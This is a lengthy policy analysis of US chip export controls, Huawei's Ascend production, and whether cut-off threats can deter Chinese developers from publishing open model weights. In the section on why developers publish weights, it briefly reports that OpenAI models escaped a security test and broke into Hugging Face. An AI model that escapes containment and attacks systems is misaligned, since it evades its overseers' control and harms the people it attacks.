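CNAS recommends that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. BIS could make periodic proof a condition of the export licence. The usual design measures how long the chip takes to answer a coded message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the 10 milliseconds in this example cover the journey both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within that time is at most 1,000 kilometres away. No part of mainland China is that close to Singapore. The same answer to a server in Hanoi would prove very little, because the Chinese border is less than 200 kilometres away.

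In December 2025, Nvidia announced location software that customers can choose whether to install. The Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for controlled chips, was still pending in Congress in the summer of 2026. Even compulsory checks would have gaps. A chip that stops responding may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be broken or disconnected, so someone has to inspect the site. The checks also work only if owners can't extract the secret code from chips in their physical possession. They would do little about chips already in China, and they don't show who rents a chip.

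More inspectors would help with the chips that stop responding. BIS had a budget of $191 million when CNAS wrote, and the White House had asked Congress for $313 million. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget from three reported cases. But an inspector abroad needs the host government's cooperation. Singapore facilitates American checks, though its prime minister said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," and the country has complained that it received only limited help from Washington with its own investigation.

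CNAS also proposes rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a US programme for securities fraud that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties. The rewards should raise the share of smuggling that investigators discover, and one informant can expose years of past shipments. For a penalty on release, though, how early investigators discover smuggling matters more than how much they discover, because learning in 2027 that a developer received 5,000 chips in 2025 does not recover the chips.

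*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes that the government certify distributors, require them to use approved shipping companies and track each shipment with digital documents. These measures would make it harder for a shipment to disappear between the factory and its first buyer. They would do less to stop a cloud company that receives its chips properly and moves some of them later, as investigators suspect Megaspeed of doing.

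Listing intermediaries is BIS's quickest remedy, but smugglers can replace a listed company with a new one. Koren and Spicher point out that procurement networks keep shifting in this way, so the Entity List loses value when BIS stops adding names to it. The Megaspeed entry also omits the company's Australian subsidiary, which the suspended 50 per cent rule would have covered automatically. Smugglers can also change routes. Kondi traced diverted shipments through Malaysia, Vietnam and India, and the last two are not among the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out for diversion risk.

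## Estimating what domestic chips can replace

A Chinese developer that loses its Nvidia chips can openly buy Chinese ones, but those are slower, and Chinese factories can't make enough of them. Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce, so how much a developer could replace depends mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips.

### What a substitute has to provide

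Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. In a 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimated that the chip does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

| Chip | Speed in H100s | Memory | Memory speed, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 0.8 | 128 GB | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | About 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 |
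| Huawei Ascend 950DT | About 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | At least 2.3 | 288 GB | 8 |

The 950 is slower than the 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, probably because Huawei changed factories. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. For the 950, Huawei relies much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose older equipment leaves more flaws. One flaw can ruin a processor, so larger processors fail more often. Each 910C contains two processors of about 665 square millimetres, which Huawei shrank to about 400 for the 950. If 70 per cent of processors measuring 137 square millimetres worked, as Epoch AI assumes in an example, about 18 per cent would work at 665 square millimetres and 35 per cent at 400.

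Training also depends on the links between chips. Nvidia connects 72 chips that can each send 0.9 terabytes of data a second, all at the same time. Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its current system joins 384 chips at 0.4 terabytes a second each, and a larger one, due at the end of 2026, will join up to 8,192. In the larger system, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how much this slows training.

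Software affects how much of a chip's speed a developer can use. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia system produced almost five times as many tokens with one serving program as with another. The world's leading AI companies have helped correct Nvidia's software, CUDA, for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature, so a developer that replaced 1,000 H100s with 2,000 Ascend 950s would probably get less work done.

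### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It divides them into 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT, which gives

750,000 × 0.5 + 430,000 × 0.8 + 320,000 × 0.5 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

That is less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. If Huawei makes 80 per cent of the Chinese total, all Chinese chipmakers together will produce about 1.1 million. Cambricon, the best-known Chinese chipmaker after Huawei, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. It needs wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips, from SMIC, and Tom's Hardware points out that SMIC would have to supply Huawei at the same time.

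SMIC probably limits the speed of Chinese chips more than their number. US export controls keep it from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process Nvidia uses for its newest chips. But in September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend processors.

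The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and Chinese suppliers, mainly CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. Huawei's 950PR chip avoids this limit by using slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity.

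Huawei's output may therefore barely grow in 2027. Chinese HBM is enough for only about 240,000 of its chips in 2026, or 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's study uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. If a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip and Huawei's share falls slightly, the supply for chips finished in 2027 would be about three and a half times as large, enough for 420,000 H100-equivalents. Another 750,000 950PR chips would bring the total to about 800,000 H100-equivalents, slightly below the figure for 2026. Smuggled memory or a decision to make more 950PRs could raise the total.

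Huawei is introducing new chips faster than it had planned. It will launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) noted that the version for training would arrive three quarters early. He also noted that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The 960 should be about twice as fast as the 950. Nvidia's chips are improving faster, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about seven times now.

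With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also considered an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese companies make 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026 and Huawei could produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. A penalty that looks severe in 2027 could therefore be much milder by 2030, at least for a developer that doesn't need to match American companies.

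### Having chips made abroad

A Chinese chip designer that can't get enough chips from SMIC could pay a foreign factory to make them. Huawei did this in 2024, when it obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. In January 2025 BIS responded by telling foreign factories and packaging companies to presume that any processor made with a modern manufacturing process is a controlled AI chip and needs a licence.

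According to ETNews (2026), a South Korean technology newspaper, a factory could overcome that presumption if BIS had approved the chip's designer. Otherwise, the factory or a packaging company approved by BIS could verify that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so a chip below the limit is unlikely to be a powerful AI processor. Small designers without BIS approval mostly relied on the transistor count. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that all of these options also required reports to BIS.

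The November 2026 rule that restricted rented computing also stopped designers from using the transistor count if they are based in China, several other countries of concern, or the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk. The same applies if a designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries. According to ETNews, the change is aimed at Chinese-owned front companies in Southeast Asia that split a design to stay under 30 billion transistors and have it made in South Korea or Taiwan.

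Such a designer now needs approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The End-User Review Committee, which also handles Entity List cases, makes that decision under BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). The committee could in principle approve a developer's chip design on condition that the developer keeps its strongest models closed. Alibaba designs its own AI chips and might value such an offer, but the committee seems unlikely to approve any large Chinese AI chip at present. For now, the rule mostly sends Chinese designers back to SMIC, where they compete with Huawei for wafers and memory.

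### Training on Chinese chips

iFlytek, a speech-recognition company in Hefei, has the longest record. BIS put it on the Entity List in October 2019 over its alleged part in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, so its case shows how a company adapts to a listing, not whether a listing deters a release. In October 2023 iFlytek and Huawei launched a joint computing platform for training large models. In January 2024 iFlytek released Spark 3.5, which it said it had trained on that platform, and a year later it said the same of Spark X1, a model that reasons step by step. iFlytek took more than four years after its listing to release a large language model trained on Chinese hardware, though for much of that time few companies anywhere were training such models. Its models have drawn far less attention than DeepSeek's.

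In 2025, DeepSeek made its first reported attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help train the model, R2, but Epoch AI reports that they couldn't complete a training run and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek had some of the best engineers in China and Huawei's direct help, so a weaker developer would probably have done no better at the time.

By April 2026, DeepSeek was using Huawei chips for some of this work. Hours after DeepSeek previewed its V4 models, Huawei announced that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not disclose whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Quartz (2026) reported that DeepSeek had trained both models on more than 32 trillion tokens, but that outsiders did not know how much of the work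 Huawei's chips had done. Huawei's "part" could mean most of those tokens or a short final stage.

Two months later, a Huawei-led group post-trained a larger model, the 1.6-trillion-weight V4-Pro, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Developers use post-training to improve a model's answers and reasoning after it has learned from its main body of text. The group adjusted all the model's weights, which requires the chips to exchange a great deal of data. But 1,000 of these chips equal only about 800 H100s, and a full training run would need tens of thousands. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote in June that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

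DeepSeek now reportedly plans to go much further. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, described the 950 as the core training hardware for its next major model. The report originated with STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial outlet that cited several industry sources, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If the 160,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek is said to be planning for Inner Mongolia were all 950s, they would equal about 80,000 H100s on paper. Suppose DeepSeek could use only 20 per cent of their top speed, half the rate usual for Nvidia chips. In 90 days they would perform

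80,000 × 2 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is enough for a very large model. It is still unknown whether DeepSeek can keep so many Huawei chips working together for three months. Training V5 should be the best test so far of how much a cut-off would hurt a leading Chinese developer.

In January 2026, Z.ai released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. A month later it released GLM-5, a much larger language model, and described using Huawei and other Chinese chips to run it. Some reports went further and claimed that Z.ai had also trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips. GLM-Image shows that Z.ai can train a fairly small model without Nvidia chips, but it is weak evidence about how the company trained its later language models, including those released since its listing.

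### Serving users is easier to move

A developer can serve users from several smaller clusters instead of one large one, so the service can continue if one cluster fails. The developer can also move the service to Huawei chips one model at a time and go back to Nvidia if something breaks.

Huawei designed the two versions of the 950 for different parts of this work. When a user sends a question, the model first processes the whole text at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. The 950PR, which has slower memory, is for this stage. The model then writes its answer one token at a time and has to keep rereading its weights from memory, so the 950DT's faster memory helps. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, but the same memory speed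 per dollar.

Models that divide their work among many small experts, as DeepSeek's do, also suit Huawei's large systems. The developer can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip stores and runs only a few. The chips then exchange many tiny messages, so how quickly a link can send each message matters more than the link's capacity. DeepSeek tested its method for distributing experts this way on Nvidia chips and on Ascend chips, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026).

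On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) identifies the model involved as V4.1 Flash. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports DeepSeek's claim that its own operations had proved Ascend chips could serve models to the highest standard. DeepSeek has reasons to praise a supplier it depends on, and Flash is its smaller model, but it serves real customers this way, which is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. Other Chinese developers can now use the same software, so a government that cuts off one of them should expect it to move its service to Huawei chips faster than DeepSeek did.

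### Do cut-offs speed up China's chip industry?

A common objection to cutting off chips is that it gives Chinese developers a reason to improve the alternatives. While a developer can buy from Nvidia, it has little reason to spend months fixing Huawei's software. Once it can't, its engineers find and report the faults, and Huawei can correct them and design better chips. In *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, Hess (2026) reported that DeepSeek was working with Huawei to design future chips, more closely than a customer normally would. Epoch AI thinks this kind of cooperation could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, although the cooperation is only beginning.

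Defenders of the controls reply that China was going to replace American chips anyway. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips, and in 2025 it steered companies away from the H20. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei is falling further behind because of export controls it has been unable to overcome. The Council's forecast of a seventeenfold gap in 2027 agrees with Epoch AI's, but both start from Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps, so neither forecast independently confirms the other.

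The objection is much stronger for software than for production. More customers would not help Huawei make more chips in the next year or two, because it already can't meet demand and lacks memory and advanced equipment. But one skilled customer can improve software for everyone, as DeepSeek did with DeepInfer.

Penalizing a single developer would add very little demand for domestic chips. To replace 15,000 H100-equivalents, the developer would need about 30,000 Ascend 950s, or 2 per cent of Huawei's output in 2026. Cutting off a small developer would hardly change China's chip industry, but DeepSeek has already begun work on Huawei's software and could speed it up if it were cut off. US controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit Huawei's production with or without such a penalty.

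### How much of the loss domestic chips could replace

Only chips beyond those a releaser would have bought anyway count towards *r*, the share of the loss that it can replace. If DeepSeek was already going to install 160,000 Huawei chips, they make it less dependent on Nvidia, but they don't replace anything it loses later. While Huawei can't meet demand, any extra chips must come from another customer's share.

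The estimates are for a developer that loses 15,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2027 and would otherwise have doubled that amount within three years. In the low case, the developer gets little priority from Huawei and uses most of its chips for training. In the high case, officials help it get chips and it uses most of them to serve users. The efficiency column shows the share of a domestic chip's rated speed that the developer can use, relative to the share it could use on an H100.

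| Case | Extra Huawei chips | Speed of each, in H100s | Efficiency compared with an H100 | H100-equivalents replaced | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, low | 4,000 | 0.5 | 50% | 1,000 | 7% |
| One year, high | 15,000 | 0.5 | 80% | 6,000 | 40% |
| Three years, low | 10,000 | 1 | 60% | 6,000 | 20% |
| Three years, high | 25,000 | 1 | 85% | 21,250 | 71% |

The chip numbers and efficiencies are guesses, and the three-year figures assume that Huawei roughly keeps to its roadmap. These estimates suggest that one developer could replace 5 to 40 per cent of its lost computing power in the first year and 20 to 70 per cent after three years. The share depends most on how many chips the developer can get. The 15,000 chips in the high case are only 1 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output, so Beijing could push the first-year share above 40 per cent if it chose to protect a particular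 developer.

If the United States cut off every Chinese developer at once, they could not all replace their lost chips by taking domestic ones from each other. Domestic chips would probably replace less than 10 per cent of the loss in the first year, because Huawei would already be selling everything it could make. After three years, they might replace 10 to 30 per cent if the shortage led Beijing to pay for more memory production than it would have otherwise.

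## Comparing the penalty with the gain from releasing

A developer may release its weights even if it can't replace most of the chips it loses, as long as it gains enough by doing so. Chinese developers have kept giving away expensive models, although this looks like poor business, and some of them have explained why.

### Why developers publish weights

Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, told ChinaTalk in November 2025 that companies publish weights partly to contribute to research and partly to win acceptance overseas. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Li as saying it is "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models". Z.ai had been on the Entity List for ten months by then, which may have made potential foreign customers warier and openness more useful to the company. But Li said only "right now", and a company that publishes weights to become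 known may stop once it is well known.

Publishing the weights helps with trust because users can run the model without sending the developer any data. In July 2026 the American company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test. The safeguards on leading closed models hindered the investigation because it involved real attack commands. According to Uren, Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. The company would have been unlikely to send the same records to a server in Beijing.

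Chinese officials count this kind of adoption as a national achievement. In July, an industry ministry official announced that worldwide downloads of Chinese open models had passed 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The number of users must be far smaller, since one company may download the same file thousands of times.

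Adoption can bring in money too. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen models as a funnel into its cloud business, whose AI revenue helps to justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, under a licence that requires large hosting companies to negotiate separate terms. Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release, so publishing the weights evidently didn't destroy its paid business. But a better model would have brought in new customers anyway, and outsiders can't separate the two effects.

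A start-up may gain more from the attention that releasing its weights brings than from revenue. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek's success showed other Chinese start-ups how much an open release could help them attract investors and staff. Outsiders who count only sales will therefore underestimate the gain from releasing.

Outsiders also improve a published model and adapt it to new hardware, at no cost to the developer. When DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their chips the same day, according to Sharma. They must have prepared in advance, so publication wasn't the only cause. But chipmakers have more reason to support a widely used model, and DeepSeek could use any chip that runs its models well if it lost access to Nvidia's. Publishing therefore tends to raise *r*, the share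 of lost compute that the releaser can replace.

Finally, the Chinese government encourages developers to release weights. In a July 2026 speech on international AI development, Xi Jinping said that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster warns against treating this as an unqualified endorsement, because Xi's next point was about risk and control. Still, a developer that stopped releasing weights because of a US threat might have to justify that decision to the Chinese government.

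### Measuring the gain and the loss in months

Outsiders can see when a company releases its models, but they can't see what a chip is worth to it. It is therefore easier to compare the loss with the gain in months of delay than in money. Write *q*₁ and *q*₀ for the earlier *p* and *q*, the chances of a cut-off if the releaser publishes and if it doesn't. Let *D* be the delay to its next major model if it suffered a full cut-off and could replace nothing. *G* is now the longest delay the releaser would accept in order to publish. The threat deters only if

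(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × (1 − *r*) × *D* > *G*

Take *D* as six months, about the extra time that Moonshot reportedly expected to need between major models, and *r* as 0.5, a plausible share for a mid-sized developer that can get both smuggled and domestic chips. Suppose the developer expects a 90 per cent chance of a cut-off if it publishes and 10 per cent if it doesn't:

(0.9 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.5) × 6 = 2.4 months

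Now suppose it thinks the government may well cut it off anyway, and puts the chances at 50 and 40 per cent:

(0.5 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) × 6 = 0.3 months, or about nine days

If the government cuts off every Chinese developer whatever it publishes, a developer is as likely to be cut off without a release as with one, so the threat gives it no reason to withhold weights. The chances used here are illustrative, and nobody outside a developer knows what its managers believe. The cut-off is equally severe in all three cases, which differ only in how likely the developer thinks it is with and without a release.

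How much a 2.4-month delay matters depends on how close the race is. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Uren. Another 2.4 months would lengthen that gap by roughly 34 to 60 per cent, which would matter to a company competing on quality. A nine-day delay, by contrast, would be shorter than the ordinary slippage in a training schedule.

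An assessor can estimate *G* by dividing the value of publishing by the cost of each month of delay. Suppose publishing a model is worth $60 million more to a company than keeping it closed, counting users, recruits and official goodwill as well as sales. If each month's delay to the next model costs $20 million, the company would accept up to three months (60 ÷ 20), so a threat worth 2.4 months of delay would fail. If each month costs $30 million, *G* falls to two months and the same threat works. A developer whose income depends on being near the frontier loses more from each month of delay, so it has a lower *G* than one that sells cheap, slightly dated models.

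A month's delay also hurts a developer more when its competitors aren't delayed too. Sharma argues that countries adopting Chinese models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. If Moonshot alone fell behind, its users could move to Qwen or DeepSeek, and it would lose much of the adoption it released its weights to gain. Those users would have fewer alternatives if every Chinese developer slowed down together. This is another reason penalizing one developer can deter it from releasing weights more than restricting all of them would.

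The company could also release only a smaller model, or wait before releasing the large one. Suppose that releasing at once is worth $60 million and releasing six months later is worth $40 million. Waiting then costs the company $20 million, which equals one month of delay from a cutoff at $20 million a month. A threatened penalty worth 2.4 months of delay, or $48 million, would be too small to prevent the release but large enough to postpone it, provided the government dropped the penalty for a company that waited. If the worry is cyberattacks, defenders could use the six months to find and fix flaws with similar models.

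The formula somewhat overstates the threat, because replacing half the lost chips removes more than half the delay. Suppose a developer trains a major model every six months and would lose half its compute in a cut-off. With no replacements, its next model would take 12 months, so *D* is six. If it replaces half of what it lost, it has three quarters of its original compute, and the model takes eight months (6 ÷ 0.75). The delay is then two months, while the formula gives three, and the strongest threat in the example falls from 2.4 months to 1.6.

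Fear of ruin, by contrast, makes the penalty a stronger deterrent. A start-up that would run out of money if its next model came six months late will take a small chance of a cut-off more seriously than the average delay suggests. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have far more money, can treat it as an ordinary business risk.

### Does a shortage of chips encourage release?

Some people argue that cutting off chips makes developers release weights more often. Webster notes that Chinese companies' limited access to chips makes it hard for them to serve users while training their next models. A company in that position can release its weights and let others serve users on their own hardware.

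A hypothetical developer has enough demand to keep 30,000 chips busy, each earning $25,000 a year. If it publishes its model's weights, competition from other hosts lowers prices by a fifth, and its licence entitles it to 10 per cent of what those hosts earn. In this simplified example, the developer always keeps its own chips fully occupied.

| | Developer has 10,000 chips for users | Developer has 30,000 chips for users |
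|---|---|---|
| Revenue if it keeps the weights closed | $250 million | $750 million |
| Revenue from its own service if it publishes | $200 million | $600 million |
| Fees from other hosts if it publishes | $40 million | None |
| Cost of publishing | $10 million | $150 million |

Publishing costs the developer 4 per cent of its revenue when it is short of chips and 20 per cent when it has plenty. A developer short of chips loses less because it would have turned most of those customers away anyway. If this is roughly how developers reason, carrying out a cut-off raises *G* for the next release. A government would then do better to threaten a cut-off than to carry one out, and a general policy of denial would be unhelpful because it both removes the threat and makes publishing cheaper.

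The main evidence against this argument is how American companies behave. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran short of capacity in early 2026, they raised prices and limited use instead of publishing their models. Webster points out that American AI companies keep even their trailing models closed, although a company short of chips could most easily let others host those. A company whose customers will pay more or wait has little reason to give its model away, and safety concerns and trade secrets are further reasons to keep it closed.

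A Chinese start-up is less able to do this, because low prices are one of the main reasons foreigners choose its models. But Alibaba publishes Qwen even though it runs one of China's largest clouds, so a company can find openness worthwhile without being severely short of chips. A shortage probably adds to the other motives for publishing, but is unlikely to be enough on its own.

Better evidence may come when the chip supply changes. If a developer started keeping its best model closed soon after a large delivery of chips, that would support the idea that the shortage had led it to release its models openly. But investors could cause the same change. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL in October 2026, and investors that large may want it to earn more from its models.

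### Beijing's part in the decision

Webster is confident that the Chinese government can stop a developer from releasing a model, by legal or other means, and he concludes that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could change their minds.

By July 2026, Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) said the limits might cover open as well as closed weights, and that officials might make leaking Chinese AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. Uren suspected that the run of highly capable open models was ending.

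The draft rules that followed were much more lenient toward open release. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export China prohibits or restricts. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, software agents and computing clusters. Exporters would need a licence for restricted technology and could not export prohibited technology. The public could comment until 15 November.

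The clearest account of the thresholds came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, reported that the catalogue uses three measures for large models:

- more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten in the world

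The first threshold is the figure the United States used in its AI Diffusion Rule. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would fall below the second. The ranking is likely to cover the models that worry other governments most. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also identifies top-ranked models as a target. Kimi K3 ranked third on one general index at its launch and second on another, so a similar model would qualify whatever its size. But a developer can't be sure how its model will rank before others have tested it, and the model may drop out of the top ten within weeks as rivals release theirs.

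The rules would also cover some models because of their training data, regardless of size. Developers could not export a model trained on what China classes as "core data", and they would need permission to export one trained on "important data".

The draft treats a restricted model differently depending on how foreigners would get it. The ministry's spokesperson described the main cases in an interview, 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

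| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Installs it in its own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs it locally for a foreign customer | Within the controls |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence, in effect on filing |

The catalogue would not cover technology that is already public, so a developer might find it easier to release its weights to the whole world than to install them for one bank in Brazil. The spokesperson explained that the government wants to support open-source innovation. The arrangement makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way to contain dangerous models.

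The ministry has proposed banning exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restricting exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. If officials applied the ban to general models that can write working attacks, Beijing would block the releases that most alarm Washington. But they may equally intend it only for specialized hacking tools, and an ordinary language model could then still get its automatic licence.

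Interim rules have applied since the day of the announcement and will last until the final catalogue takes effect. Exporters must register before they export any listed technology, and the ministry counts licensing Chinese technology for use abroad as an export. Exporters must also name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, a requirement poorly suited to a file that anyone can download.

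By 22 October, six days later, the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian had reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to reporters' questions, and the account has reason to present the new system as working smoothly. If the report is right, officials treat publication as something a developer must clear with them first, and they cleared these two companies quickly.

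This changes the comparison for any developer that the United States threatens. If Beijing refuses permission, the developer won't publish and the American threat is unnecessary. If Beijing grants it, the United States would be penalizing a company for something its own government had approved. China retaliated when BIS introduced the 50 per cent ownership rule, and the developer may expect trade negotiators to protect it again. It may also expect officials to find it more Huawei chips. Suppose these hopes lower *q*₁ from 0.9 to 0.6 and raise *r* from 0.5 to 0.7. The threat then falls from 2.4 months to

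(0.6 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.7) × 6 = 0.9 months

State approval of a release may weaken the threat of a cutoff more than a large smuggling network would, because it affects both the developer's access to chips and how likely the developer thinks the penalty is.

It also gives Washington the option of negotiating with Beijing. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. Beijing could end automatic licences for models above some level of cyber capability, which would bind every Chinese developer at once, including those with enough chips to ignore an American penalty. But it may not want to. The Trivium China Podcast describes officials as trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks and controllability, and the October draft leans towards competitiveness, at least for open weights.

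### Releasers outside China

The same test gives very different results for developers elsewhere, mainly because of what the United States already denies them and which legal instrument it would use. The numbers below are again invented, and they assume a longer delay of 12 months for developers that now buy American chips freely or under licence and have no large domestic chip industry.

| Releaser and penalty | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | *r* | *D*, months | Weight of the threat |
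|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer already fully cut off by US sanctions | 1 | 1 | Any | Any | None |
| European developer, Entity List entry | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 12 | 2.2 months |
| European developer, blocking sanctions it believes in | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 12 | 9.7 months |
| European developer, blocking sanctions it doubts | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 12 | 1.1 months |
| Malaysian developer, refusal of licences | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 12 | 5 months |

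A developer that US sanctions have already cut off has nothing more to lose from this penalty. The United States could only offer to restore some access in return for not releasing weights, which would probably mean giving up some other aim of the sanctions.

The threat of export controls also does not deter American developers, because BIS has no power to list a US company or to license chip sales within the United States. The government would need some other law to stop Meta or Reflection AI from publishing weights. Sharma thinks American laboratories treat open models as a side project, so many of them might not need much persuading to stop releasing them.

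A European developer depends on Nvidia, but it could still rent chips if BIS listed it, since the November 2026 rule doesn't cover European customers. That is why *r* is as high as 0.8 in the second row. Blocking sanctions would cut off most rentals too, so the threat of them would be very serious if the developer believed it. But the developer would have good reason to doubt that the United States would treat a company in an allied country like a terrorist financier for publishing a model, especially while American companies publish their own.

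The penalty may be most usable against developers in countries that get their chips under licence, as Malaysia has since November 2026. American officials could approve chips for a Malaysian data centre on condition that it did not serve any developer that had published a dangerous model. The penalty would then cover rented compute as well as chip purchases. The Malaysian government has responded quickly to American pressure before. In 2025 it announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day, as Sharma recounts. However, withdrawing an announcement is easy, and no Malaysian developer had to give up a release.

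The United States may rarely need to cut off chips and cloud computing in Southeast Asia. Sharma reports that the region's flagship models are built on a mix of American and Chinese ones. A developer that adapts already published weights is unlikely to release anything much more dangerous than the original.

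## Making the threat depend on release: Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot

A threat deters a company from publishing its weights only if the company thinks that publishing makes a cut-off much more likely. A government can encourage that view by convincing the company that it will carry out the threat, and that it will leave the company alone if the weights stay private. Officials usually try to convince companies of the first and neglect the second.

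### Why a threat needs a promise

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he also believes that nobody will shoot if he stops, because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Likewise, Schelling would sometimes warn one of his children that bad behaviour would make him angry, but when another child remarked that "Daddy's mad already," the warning lost all its force.

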